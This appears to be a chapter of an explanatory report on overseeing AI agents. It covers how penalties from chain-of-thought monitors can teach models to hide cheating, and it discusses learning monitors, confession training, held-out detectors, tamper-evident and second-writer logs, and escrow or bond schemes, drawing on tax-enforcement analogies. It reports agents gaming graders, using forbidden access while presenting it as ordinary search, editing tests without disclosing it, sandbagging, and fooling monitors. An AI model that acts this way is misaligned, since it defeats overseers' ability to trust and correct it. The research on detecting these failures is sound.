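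Later work suggests that penalties are not the only cause of misleading reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of task, each with a loophole in the grading. On two of the three, the reasoning became misleading without any penalty. Adding a monitor's penalty made it more misleading on all three. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating while fooling the monitor, much like the purchasing agent in the calculation above.

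The researchers prevented most of this by also rewarding reasoning that helps predict the answer. For each attempt, they compared the probability of the answer given its own reasoning with the average probability given the reasoning from all 16 attempts at the same problem. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is based on the logarithm of their ratio, 4. Innocent-looking reasoning followed by a cheat earns little, because it does not make the cheat more predictable. With this reward, the model unlearned cheating on the coding task and never began cheating on the mathematics task. It still cheated on the third task, but much less.

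A model could game such a reward, for example by copying the answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues explained the reward to a larger model, it copied the answer more often, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1 percent of attempts.

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, offer an explanation for why some experiments find hidden reasoning and others don't. A penalty on reasoning is dangerous when it conflicts with the reward for the answer. If the task rewards cheating and the monitor penalizes any mention of it, the model can earn the reward and avoid the penalty only by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. A reward for writing in capital letters creates no conflict, because a model can describe a cheat in capitals. In tests on two tasks, reasoning became hard to monitor under conflicting rewards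 and stayed informative under the other rewards. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may be why some earlier experiments found no hiding.

This narrows Baker and colleagues' warning but doesn't contradict it, because their task rewarded cheating. An overseer can remove the conflict by closing the loophole in the grading. Training can even make reasoning more informative at first, though Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that this depends strongly on the training data.

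### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

A fixed monitor does not adapt as the agent learns. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ODCV-Bench, train the monitor as well as the agent. The monitor reads the complete record of a run and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that there was none. A fixed verifier then checks the accusation and, if the evidence supports it, deducts points from the agent.

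The monitor gains points for a correct accusation and loses them for a false accusation or a missed deception. It scores zero when it correctly finds no deception. Unlike the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, it is not penalized for checking, so it has no incentive to stop checking when the agent improves.

The paper proves that, with a perfect verifier, both agent and monitor are honest in every equilibrium if the expected penalty exceeds the advantage from deception. For the purchasing agent, this is the familiar condition that *p*(4 + *F*) must exceed 4. When task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the researchers recommend any penalty weight above 1. A weight just above 1 is enough only if every deception leads to the full deduction. If the verifier accepts 76 percent of correct accusations, as one of the researchers' verifiers did, the weight must exceed 1.32.

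In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-8B answered questions by searching for information, but it also had forbidden access to the correct answers.

| Training | Correct answers without forbidden access | Used forbidden access | Used it and presented the result as ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Penalties from a fixed monitor | 35% | 37% | 4% |
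| Penalties from a monitor that learns | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Two smaller agents still used the forbidden access in nearly every run under the fixed monitor. In a role-playing task, deception under the fixed monitor fell at first and then rose sharply. With the learning monitor, the deception rate was 6 to 9 percent, depending on the model. The researchers describe this as near zero, but the rates varied a lot between test cases.

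Much of the success depended on the verifier. One of its checks confirmed that the evidence the monitor quoted appeared in the record of the run. Without this check, the verifier approved half of the unsound accusations, and the agent used the forbidden access 99.9 percent of the time.

The paper also proves that honesty still holds when the verifier makes mistakes, provided they are small enough. If the verifier can only accept or reject an accusation, its error rate must be below 25 percent. The proof requires this even in the worst case, but the researchers measured only averages. A verifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time on average might be wrong every time about one kind of deception, and the agent could learn to use it. The researchers also report that a monitor with 3 billion parameters successfully supervised an agent with 8 billion, but the verifier still had 8 billion, so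 the smaller model was not overseeing the agent alone.

### Rewarding disclosure separately

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that agents that had edited a test file rarely disclosed the edit in a channel that someone was accountable for reading. OpenAI's confession training, tested in December 2025, rewards such disclosure directly without changing the score for the task.

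In a confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of all its answers. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke instructions in 20 percent of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

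The reward model can make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it with false confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. If a false confession fools the reward model half the time, an honest one scores better as long as the reward model can confirm it more often than that. Confirming an admission is fairly easy because the model points to the specific fault. The researchers tested this with a weak reward model that scored both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool it about the answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all the failures.

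Most of the missed confessions came from confusion. The instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake, and rewarding honesty more would fix neither problem. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly when people ask about something, but not disclose what they did not know to ask about.

Their follow-up in January 2026 found that training mainly turned expressions of doubt into clear admissions. Results got worse on one test for deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against releasing high-scoring models. This resembles the reports in *Unfinished-Bench* that described an action without calling it a violation. In many other tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, although some of these tests measured the influence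 of a hint rather than misconduct.

Training a model to admit small errors may also make it more honest about larger matters. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026), researchers trained models to admit simple factual errors, then gave them a hidden objective to pursue alongside a user's task and questioned them about it afterwards. The models' answers identified hidden objectives almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale that counts both misses and false alarms, while the untrained model lied and scored 0. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* reports that training a model on admissions of errors it had never made worked better than training it on admissions of its own. The researchers assigned the hidden objectives, so these results are weaker evidence about aims that a model picks up unnoticed during training.

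### Leniency for taxpayers who come forward

Tax authorities also offer better terms to people who disclose evasion before anyone discovers it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out in 1994 that someone who comes forward should lose slightly less than they would lose on average by staying silent. People then do better by coming forward, the expected penalty for the offence barely falls, and the authority no longer has to investigate those who report themselves.

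If the detection probability in the purchasing example is 50 percent and the penalty is 6 points, hiding a shortcut scores 9 on average, and taking no shortcut scores 10.

| Points deducted on disclosure | Score for a disclosed shortcut | Best choice at the start | Best choice after a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | No shortcut | Hide it |
| 4.5 | 9.5 | No shortcut | Disclose it |
| 3 | 11 | Take the shortcut | Disclose it |

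A deduction between 4 and 5 points solves the problem from the start of the running example, where a harsher response to disclosure discouraged both the shortcut and honesty about it. This range exists only because detection is fairly likely. At a detection probability of 3 percent, an agent that hides the shortcut loses just 0.3 points on average. It will disclose only if it loses even less by doing so, and the shortcut then carries almost no penalty.

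Offshore accounts provide some evidence on the role of detection. From 2009 to 2018, the IRS ran programmes that let holders of undeclared foreign accounts pay a set penalty and generally avoid prosecution. It was also pressing foreign banks for the names of their American customers. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), Niels Johannesen, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues estimated that this enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. Most did so outside the programmes and never admitted to earlier evasion, so the IRS gained future tax but learned little about what it had missed. Firms in Ecuador were similarly selective and often admitted exactly the revenue the tax authority had already found.

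Leniency can also encourage the offence if people expect it. A taxpayer who expects another amnesty can hide income now and settle cheaply later. OpenAI's design avoids much of this risk in a way that tax law cannot, because the reward for a confession applies only to the confession and training does not directly reinforce the misconduct confessed. Any penalty the overseer would have imposed without the confession still applies.

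This separation lasts only as long as developers do not use confessions against the model. If they deduct points from the task score for each violation the model admits, it again has an incentive to hide violations. Developers can still use confessions to find a loophole in the grading and close it for all later runs, as a tax authority might use voluntary disclosures to learn which banks to investigate. The separation also does not prevent the harm, because a model that keeps the 4 points for each shortcut it confesses has no reason to stop taking shortcuts.

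### Keeping detection signals out of training

If training against a detector can teach a model to evade it, a developer might reserve some detectors for evaluation and never let them affect the score. In the HACKTRACE experiment, after the model had learned to evade the word-based detector, another detector that the researchers had kept out of that training run still flagged 96 percent of the cheating.

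But a detector that never affects training doesn't correct the behaviour it detects. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers already train on imperfect signs of good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge, and that this has mostly made models better. On this view, developers have to decide which signals to train on and which to keep out of training.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a developer believes that a new model has an 80 percent chance of being honest, an 18 percent chance of hiding harm in a way the detector catches, and a 2 percent chance of hiding harm undetected. Honesty is then 40 times as likely as undetected dishonesty. If training against the detector eliminates detectable dishonesty but leaves that ratio unchanged, the chance of honesty rises to 97.6 percent and the chance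 of undetected dishonesty rises to 2.4 percent. Training reduces the risk of undetected dishonesty only if it raises the ratio to more than 49 to 1.

The comparison assumes that the developer would fix or abandon any model the detector flags, but a developer under commercial pressure might release it anyway. Keeping the detector out of training would then leave a 20 percent chance of releasing a dishonest model, and training against the detector would be much safer. Keeping a detector out of training is therefore worthwhile only if the developer will act on its results.

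A detector held out of training may also lose accuracy. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research, trained Qwen3-8B against one detector at a time and tracked several others. Training against a detector that read the model's internal states weakened the ones that read its text, and training against a weak text detector sometimes weakened the internal ones. Training against a strong detector made most of the others more accurate. The experiment used one model, one task and few runs per condition, so the individual effects are uncertain. In some cases, cheating scored lower than before on a held-out detector but still higher than honest work, so a new threshold could have restored much of the detector's value.

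Developers have also found it hard to keep the reasoning they monitor separate from the signals they train on. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during training, against company policy. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. It noted that the affected grader had scored only 1.5 percent of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but there was so much training that even a small share could matter. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the affected models had learned to leave out signs of dangerous aims. At Anthropic, the same kind of error exposed the reasoning to graders in 8 percent of training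 episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Anthropic's case that the risks were low did not rely much on reading the models' reasoning.

For the purchasing agent, the safest signal to train on is probably the certifier's list of suppliers, because the agent can't improve its result by rewording a report. The company could reserve the agent's written reasoning and customer complaints for evaluation. If these reveal a frequent but minor harm, it may still make sense to train against it directly, since the harm would otherwise continue while the company looks for its cause.

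## Proposals for independent records and withheld credit

Few AI agents are covered by independent records comparable to a certifier's list or an employer's wage report. The tools an agent uses, the businesses it deals with, the people it affects and other agents could each supply one. Most proposals for collecting these records date from 2026, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

### Who could write the second record

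*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for three measures. Identifiers would let other people know whether they are dealing with an AI agent and which one. Real-time monitoring would catch problems as they arise, and activity logs would help investigators trace effects that appear late or are spread over many people. The identifiers may matter as much as the logs, because a supplier can't complain about an agent if it doesn't know one was involved.

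| Possible writer | What it can confirm | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway, payment system or other tool | That the agent sent an email or payment, and to whom | Whether the action was harmful |
| Supplier or customer | What the agent ordered and what arrived | Harm to anyone else |
| Person affected | Harm that they noticed | Harm they cannot trace to an agent |
| Another agent | Work it took part in or reviewed | Errors that both agents tend to make |

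An agent's log usually comes from the harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in all of them, and that 13 kept nothing an outsider could check. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

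### Unaltered logs can still be incomplete

Many proposals try to make tampering with logs detectable. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also anchors its audit trail on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

These methods protect an entry only after the harness has written it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's integrity check.

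Records can also have gaps without sabotage. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. This and one other kind of refusal left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, with no sign that anything was missing.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the problem is general. Suppose a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends, and the agent's signed log shows three emails, all approved. The log would be the same if the agent had sent a fourth email without approval and left it out. Nobody can confirm the firm's claim from the log alone, however strong the signatures. But if every email had to pass through a mail gateway run by another team, the gateway's log would include the fourth.

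One email that verifiably went out without approval is enough to disprove such a claim, while confirming it takes much more evidence. Zhao therefore recommends naming a second writer to record every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records.

### A test of a second record

Dai and colleagues built such a record for coding agents, a ledger kept outside the harness. One part logged every message to and from the model, and another logged every program started and file changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. An entry found only in the ledger pointed to an omission, and one found only in the harness's record pointed to a fabricated or altered entry.

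In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs and then altered one entry in a copy of each of 66 records. The software found 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it found SWE-agent's real gaps in 15 of them.

Readers without the ledger did much worse. On another set of records, the best AI reader noticed 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the unaltered records. Panels of three people noticed 37 percent and wrongly suspected 10 percent. An overseer would probably gain more from a second record than from a better auditor reading the first one.

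The researchers also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to insert false entries that would pass. Invented text failed in all 65 attempts, but reusing a genuine sentence from the same record worked in all 35. A one-line fix closed this gap.

Each part of the ledger compensated for weaknesses in the other. In one experiment, the harness falsely reported to the model that a failing test had passed and wrote the same false result in its own record. The message part of the ledger then contained the false result too, but the other part held the test program's own failure code, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

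The ledger has limits for an overseer looking for hidden harms. It confirms that a model made a statement, not that the statement is true, so the overseer still has to compare the agent's final report with the recorded actions. It also covers only what happens on the computer, so it would include an order to an uncertified supplier but not the fact that the supplier lacks a certificate. The tasks in the experiment lasted at most seven minutes, so longer work remains untested.

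### Receipts, complaints and other agents

The overseer needs a record from someone else for events outside the computer. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) ranks receipts by who can vouch for them. Public data that anyone can check and receipts signed by an infrastructure provider, such as a database host, are good enough for automatic compensation. A receipt signed by the agent operator's own software goes to an arbitrator, and a claimant's unsupported account ranks lowest.

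A trustworthy receipt may not show what an auditor needs to know. *RAILS* (2026) points out that an agent can make a valid payment to an honest merchant, receive what it ordered and still harm its user by ordering the wrong thing. Similarly, a supplier's delivery receipt does not show that the supplier has a safety certificate.

Affected people can report harms that no system was designed to catch, but they have to notice the harm and know whom to tell. Other agents may notice more, but they don't reliably volunteer what they notice. No agent alerted a human during the July attack on Hugging Face. In the team experiment by Ozer and colleagues, only the two Claude models usually reported a dishonest teammate.

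*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* assigned the checking to an agent instead. One GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them. The second agent approved at most 9 percent of proposals that were close to a risk limit and came with no checkable claims, even though all of them were within the limit. When the first agent added a few specific claims, such as the purpose of the trade and whether its risk was within the limit, the approval rate rose above 96 percent. At most about 1 percent of all approved trades broke the rules.

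That result is better evidence for the value of checkable claims than for deterrence by audits, because approved trades broke the rules just as rarely when the second agent never audited. The audits also compared claims with perfect information, which a real witness would not have.

### Logging and incident-reporting law

Tax law requires employers and banks to report on taxpayers, but the closest laws for AI mostly require developers to report on themselves, and many do not cover an ordinary AI purchasing agent.

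| Law | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Make automatic logging possible | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Document and report serious incidents | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
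| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates for Article 12 when it postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Zhao notes that Article 12 requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A log written only by the agent's harness might therefore satisfy the article.

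The postponement did not change the AI Act's general starting date, so incident reporting under Article 73 kept its original date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much Article 73 covers before then.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's text, published as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines these incidents narrowly. They include certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially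 increases such a risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a falsified purchase order would cause.

California's first AI safety law, SB 53, apparently did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

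SB 53 does let people other than the developer report problems. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees who report violations have legal protection. But incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a company harmed by an agent cannot compare the developer's report with its own logs. From 2027, the state must publish only anonymized yearly totals and similar summary information.

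### Withheld credit, escrow and bonds

A second record changes little if nobody acts on it. Withholding payment, as is done with tax, puts the burden on the agent or its provider to produce evidence before getting the money.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) use escrow, in which a neutral party or program holds the customer's payment until the work is done. The system by Bindschaedler and his colleagues instead has the agent's provider deposit its own money as a bond, which a harmed customer can claim. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), also uses a bond of this kind.

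| Proposal | Money held | Who releases it | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Trust* | Customer's fee | An evaluator | Records of the completed work | Until the evaluator has checked |
| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | Customer's payment | Proof-checking software | A proof that the task records meet the goal | Until the proof, or a refund at the deadline |
| Hua and colleagues | Provider's deposit | An independent verifier | Signed log of tool use | Up to three days for the provider to supply the log |
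| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Operator's bond | Software, or an arbitrator in harder cases | Signed receipts for the damage and the repair | A period for challenges |

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a system that already uses escrow, the Agent Commerce Protocol. One shared contract holds the payment for every job and, if the job succeeds, pays the agent's provider, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. An evaluator paid only for approving work would, like the provider, gain from approval, so the fee should be the same whether the evaluator approves or rejects the work.

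*Proof-Carrying Contracts* does without a human evaluator. In its example, an agent has to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa within a budget. Payment is released when the agent proves that the task records satisfy these conditions. The proof cannot correct errors in the records, so if somebody falsely entered the visa as granted, a valid proof would still release the money.

Hua and colleagues' bond covers specific promises, such as that an agent will email only people on a given list. After every recorded action, the customer receives a signed fingerprint of the log. A customer who notices a violation files a claim with a deposit, which discourages false claims. The provider then has three days to give the full log to the verifier. If the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the customer wins, so the provider gains nothing by losing the evidence.

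Hua and colleagues ran their checks on 709 runs with violations from three sets of agent tests and detected 63.6 percent of them. The rate rose to 79.8 percent after they changed some of the harnesses to record facts such as a user's approval in a fixed format, with false alarms in 7.4 percent of clean runs. The checks found 93 percent of violations where planted text had hijacked the agent, but only 18 percent in customer-service tasks. The fixed-format records raised the customer-service rate to 60 percent.

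The researchers measured all of these detection rates by checking every run, whereas a real provider pays only if a customer notices something and files a claim. If customers noticed one violation in ten, even the 79.8 percent rate would give a detection probability of only 8 percent.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose repairing damage before paying compensation for it. If an agent deletes too many database rows, software first restores a backup, and the bond covers only the remaining loss. In a simulated database, this reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs. Having an ordinary company hold the bond covered losses equally well, so the blockchain is useful mainly when the parties do not trust any one company to hold the money.

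Their automatic payouts also depend on someone being willing to challenge a false claim. Suppose both sides put up $100 and checking the claim costs $10. A challenge is worthwhile if the claim is at least 55 percent likely to be false. If both sides put up $10 and checking costs $8, the threshold rises to 90 percent, so many small false claims would succeed.

The agent can keep working during the challenge period as long as the bond covers every open claim and the next action, so the main cost of the delay is the money tied up in the bond. Cancellation periods have a similar purpose, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that they work only at human speed, which could be too slow for fast-moving agents.

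All four proposals affect the company's money, not the agent's score, so they could make agents more honest only if providers respond by training or choosing agents differently.

### Completing the purchasing example

Suppose the company matches every order against the certifier's list, which reveals 90 percent of purchases from uncertified suppliers, and the existing audits find 3 percent of the rest. The detection probability *p* rises from 0.03 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.903, and the penalty needed to deter hiding drops from about 129 points to about 0.43 points.

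The agent may also be able to gain the same 4 points by choosing a certified supplier but skipping a required inspection, which nobody outside the company records. For this shortcut, *p* is still 0.03 and the penalty needed is still about 129 points. The actual penalty is 6 points, so training would favor skipping inspections.

Now suppose the company withholds the 4 extra points for a fast, cheap order until an outside record confirms that the order met the requirement.

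| | Uncertified supplier | Skipped inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.903 | 0.03 |
| Average score from hiding, points granted at once | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| Penalty needed, points granted at once | 0.43 | 129 |
| Average score from hiding, 4 points withheld | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Penalty needed, 4 points withheld | Any above zero | Any above zero |

Withholding credit adds little in the supplier case, because matching had already solved most of the problem. It makes a large difference in the inspection case, even though it doesn't improve detection, because an agent whose record is missing no longer gets the points it would have kept under matching.

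Withholding the points hurts honest agents if nobody records inspections, because an agent that inspected the goods and still finished quickly would never receive its 4 points. The company could solve this by paying an outside inspector to confirm a visit. Releasing the points when the customer confirms delivery would be a mistake, because delivery isn't evidence of an inspection, and the penalty needed would return to 129 points.

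The table also assumes that nobody gives a false confirmation. If a supplier provided a false inspection certificate half the time, the penalty needed would be about 65 points. Withheld credit gives the agent less reason to leave things out and more reason to obtain false evidence, much as tax refunds in Pakistan gave firms a reason to buy false invoices.

Delay also causes problems in training. If confirmation takes two days, the company must either pause training or update the model with results from a version that is two days old. The company can avoid the wait in a simulated task because it already knows whether the simulated supplier has a certificate. Slow confirmations could also teach the agent to prefer suppliers that respond quickly, even when they aren't the best choice.

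### Testing the designs against likely failures

The skipped inspection is a case of displacement, like the added costs in Ecuador. Withholding credit on unrecorded routes helps, but closing those routes is better where possible. Dai and colleagues closed them by confining each run to a network whose only exit passed through the ledger's logging software. No other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. Physical events such as inspections don't pass through a single exit like this, so the company would still need to audit some of them at random.

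Collusion is harder to prevent when the purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent are copies of one model, because they might give the same false account without communicating. Using a different model for one of them would reduce shared errors, but both would still have an interest in completing the sale. It is better to get confirmation from someone who would be harmed by giving a false one, such as a certifier with a reputation to protect, or from simple software such as a mail gateway. Bonds have a similar problem, since a provider could deliberately break a promise in a session with itself and pay out its whole deposit to its own account. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the damage to the provider's reputation to deter it.

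Some harms appear only after the agent has received its points. Suppose complaints expose 10 percent of skipped inspections within a month and 40 percent within a year. If the company can take back points for up to a month, *p* is 0.127 and the penalty needed is about 27 points. If it can do so for up to a year, *p* is 0.418 and the penalty needed is 5.6 points, so the 6-point penalty would be enough. A provider's bond can stay in place for a year, but a model may well have been replaced by then. For the model, late complaints are more useful for identifying shortcuts its successor should not learn, provided the company has kept logs that connect each complaint to its order.

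Other harms have no witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation from their bonds, because nobody can reliably limit or measure the loss in advance. They recommend strict approval before such actions. An agent could still describe the action misleadingly to the approver, so the approver should see the actual recipient and file, not the agent's summary.

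Detailed logs also threaten privacy. An overseer that keeps every email an agent handles holds a lot of information about people who never agreed to this, and Chan and colleagues also discuss how it could concentrate power in a few companies. Hua and colleagues put only fingerprints of the log on the public ledger, and the provider keeps the contents to itself unless there is a claim. An agent can also prove a limited fact, such as that an account holds enough money, without revealing the balance. The certifier's list needs no customer data. But an overseer that keeps less data is less able to investigate harms it did not foresee.

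The hardest case is a developer that owns the logs and may itself be at fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and the companies that deploy agents responsible for protecting the logs from tampering, and either could have something to hide. Hua and colleagues' rule that a missing log means losing the case is a good response to deletion, but it assumes that the provider installed the logging software honestly.

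When the company running an agent buys its model from someone else, the seller has a separate copy of the messages. Dai and colleagues retrieved one seller's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched their own ledger exactly. No such outside copy exists when a developer runs its own model, as OpenAI did in July. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than METR had in that investigation. For the AI systems it supervises, it can enter premises, copy records, order a company to retain data and appoint independent auditors. But an order to retain data cannot recover logs the company has already erased, and OpenAI had already erased the agents' earlier message board. If developers regularly sent fingerprints of their logs to an outside party, investigators could at least tell that a log had existed and was now missing.
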